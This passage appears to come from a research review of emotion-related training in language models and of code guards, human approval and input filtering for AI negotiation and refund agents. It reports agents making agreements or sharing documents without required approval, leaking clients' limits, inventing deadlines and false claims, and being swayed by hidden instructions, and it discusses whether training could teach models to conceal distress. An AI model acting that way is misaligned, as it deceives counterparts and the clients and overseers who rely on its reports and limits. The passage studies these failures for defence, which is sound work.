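Training the model on 650 calm replies mixed with ordinary ones left it as frustrated as before, and training it on the replies of an enthusiastic "teacher" made it slightly worse. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better reply in a pair more likely relative to the worse, needed only 280 pairs to reduce the share of replies scoring 5 or more for frustration from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs concerned number puzzles, but the improvement extended to factual questions and hostile users. Scores on mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall.

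The trained model still often failed to recover once distress had begun. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more.

A calmer model isn't necessarily firmer, as the training examples show. In one preferred reply, which has a frustration score of 0, the model tells the user he is absolutely right to challenge it again and says "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". In another, it thanks the user for his persistence. Training on such pairs could teach a model to give way politely. It also seems odd for a reply containing "I feel terrible" to score 0, so the 0.3% figure may depend on how the judge interprets an apology.

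Soligo and colleagues did not report whether training changed how often Gemma gave up a correct answer. Their tests included the question "What is the capital of France?", followed by two messages telling the model it was wrong. Rescoring those replies for whether the model abandoned Paris would be an easy test of concession.

### What ordinary training did to Claude

Developers' usual training changes emotion readings even without targeting them. The finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gloomier and less playful readings just before its replies than the version trained only to predict text. Sofroniew and colleagues found similar changes for neutral and emotionally charged questions (r = 0.90), though they were somewhat larger for the charged ones. Training therefore seems to have shifted Claude's general tone rather than taught it a particular response to pressure. The changes were also larger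 in later layers, which fits the idea that those readings reflect the tone of the coming reply.

In one test, a user who had stopped talking to most people asked Claude not to tell him to spend less time with it. The earlier version said it was honoured by his trust before raising concerns, while the finished version called his isolation a warning sign. The finished version refused his request more firmly, but training changed many things at once, so the change in its emotion representations may not be the reason. The comparison also assumes that each emotion vector represents the same thing in both versions.

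### Could training teach concealment?

If training penalises a model for displaying distress, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer representing itself as distressed, or by keeping that representation and leaving it out of the text. In the second case, the representation could still affect the price or refund the model agrees to. Sofroniew and colleagues raised this concern, and also worry that a model that learns to hide one thing may become secretive or dishonest about others.

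Soligo and colleagues looked for concealment in Gemma and found two reasons to doubt it. Training only the model's last 20 layers didn't work well, but training a few central layers worked nearly as well as training every layer. If the model had only learned to avoid certain words, changing the final layers might have been enough.

They also measured how strongly each layer favoured words for different emotions. In frustrated conversations, the original model's middle layers favoured words for negative emotions more than usual, with a peak about 1.5 standard deviations above their usual level. When the trained model processed the same text, the peak was about 0.5 standard deviations.

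Neither result rules out concealment, which could also originate in a model's central layers. A measure based on emotion words might miss a state that the model isn't about to put into words, such as the one the "deflection" vectors seem to detect in Claude. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because a reading can only be checked against the text. They expect concealment to be a greater risk in more capable models.

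Training an agent's decisions rather than its emotions may be safer, because a penalty for selling below cost gives the model no reason to hide an emotion. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter sales agent lost a point of reward whenever it broke a rule, including the rule against quoting a price below cost. Its violation rate fell from 43.3% to 1.3%. However, violations included badly formatted messages, and the buyers didn't apply emotional pressure.

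### Limits that the agent cannot change

Even a well-trained agent sometimes breaks a rule. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that o4-mini occasionally sold below cost when the buyer's budget was very low, but never did so when budgets were larger. A company can prevent this with ordinary code that checks every offer before it takes effect.

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check against 50 simulated buyers who made extreme offers, tried to extract private information or wasted time. The seller opened at $180 and could go no lower than $90. Without the check, GPT-5.4-mini reached a deal in 94% of negotiations but broke a rule in 88%. With it, 48 of the 50 negotiations ended in a deal without a violation, up from 6, and no offer that broke a coded rule got through.

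The code only compares two numbers, so its result doesn't depend on whether the buyer was angry, whether the anger was real or which vector represented it. A buyer therefore can't get past it with a more moving story. This matters because Long and colleagues found that sellers optimised to use emotion learned to invent deadlines and make false claims about their goods. A defence that works against a fixed set of angry messages may fail against a counterpart who keeps trying new ones.

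A minimum price doesn't prevent concessions above it. If the bicycle's minimum is $150, the seller can still drop from $185 to $165. In Shi and colleagues' test, the code replaced an offer below the minimum with the minimum itself, so a buyer who pushed the seller below the minimum would get the lowest permitted price. Repeating the seller's last valid offer would avoid this.

Code can also limit how quickly a price changes. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a guard for an online shop's pricing agent that cuts back any price increase above 50%. Without a guard, agents proposed forbidden prices or advertising budgets in 82.7% of adversarial scenarios. That agent wasn't bargaining with anyone, but a similar guard could limit a seller's price cuts to, say, $5 per round. The limit would slow justified concessions, such as a discount after the buyer finds a crack in the frame, just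 as much as unjustified ones.

An agent can concede without making an offer, as when a seller says "I can't go below $150." Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents that negotiated refunds, bills and sales on someone's behalf. A code guard removed nearly all of one model's unauthorised agreements but didn't affect what the model revealed in its messages. Across 17 models, agents told the other side their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. When a simple program that otherwise bargained well revealed the limit in one sentence, its share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to 0, because the counterpart offered exactly that limit and stayed there, which real counterparts may not do.

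Liu also compared tactics that changed only the counterpart's wording. False deadlines and invented policies had no clear effect on how often agents breached their duties, but instructions hidden in a message raised breaches by 16 points. None of the tactics used anger or grief, so the comparison doesn't show that emotional appeals of that kind are harmless.

A second language model that approves each message can miss the same problems as the first. In all five cases of a test in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), a model missed at least one requirement that its prompt had left out. A judge that read the same prompt approved four of the five. Because the judge hadn't been told the requirements either, the result mostly shows that a check needs its own copy of the rules.

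### Setting the price without reading the message

A company could also hide the other party's tone from the component that sets the price. In *TERMS-Bench*, a program makes the counterpart's decisions and a language model only puts them into words. A shop could build its seller similarly, with a pricing component that sees only the offers and verified facts.

The evidence for this defence is indirect. Some models got better prices in that test without the counterpart's words, but removing the words also removed threats and hints about urgency. Nobody has tested the full design against angry buyers.

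The drawback is that messages contain facts as well as tone. If the buyer reports a cracked frame, something has to extract that fact and pass it on. If a language model does this, the buyer's anger could affect which faults it records. A fixed form with fields for the fault, a photograph and the offer would limit this effect.

The agent's own words may also need filtering. Soligo and colleagues found that when Gemma couldn't see its earlier replies, about 14% of its answers to unsolvable puzzles showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% normally. In a negotiation, replacing the agent's earlier messages with a neutral summary of the offers so far might have a similar effect and still let the agent remember what it had promised.

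### Who approves the exceptions?

Fixed rules need exceptions, and a person can decide when to make them, but this works only if the agent can't skip getting approval. In Liu's tests, an agent could use one turn to ask its client for approval, yet models made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Code should therefore block a refund that needs an exception until a person has approved it.

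The client in those tests was a program. Shi and colleagues describe sending difficult cases to a person but didn't test this step, so the benefit of human approval is an extrapolation. People also concede to anger, as the phone sellers did in 2004, so a reviewer who reads a furious message may be no firmer than the agent. Showing the reviewer the dates, reason and documents without the message would remove some of that pressure.

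### One refund, two customers

Suppose a bicycle shop gives refunds for 30 days after a sale. If a close relative of the customer dies during that time, the customer can extend the period to 60 days by sending a death notice. Two customers ask for a refund on day 45. One lost her father on day 20 and attaches the notice. The other has changed his mind and pretends to be furious.

| Defence | Bereaved customer | Customer feigning anger |
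|---|---|---|
| Steering the agent away from "loving" | Refund may become less likely, and the reply may be harsh | Refund may become less likely |
| Code that blocks all refunds after 30 days | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused |
| Code that blocks late refunds but sends documented exceptions to a person | Refunded after a delay | Correctly refused |

The steering row is extrapolated from tests of sycophancy in Claude. Steering doesn't distinguish customers who have a valid reason from those who don't, so it may make the agent more reluctant to help both. In Basta and colleagues' terms, it could raise c without improving d′. Capping an anger reading might avoid this problem for the bereaved customer if she writes calmly, but grieving people are sometimes angry.

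The simple block always stops both the improper refund and the justified one, because its rule leaves out the bereavement clause in the shop's policy. Adding the clause fixes this case, but the next case that nobody foresaw will again need a person.

The third defence produces the right answer for both customers if the agent passes on the notice and the reviewer follows the policy. It doesn't have to detect that the second customer's anger is fake, because even real anger wouldn't qualify him for a refund. He could still come back with an invented death and a forged notice, which the reviewer would then have to check.
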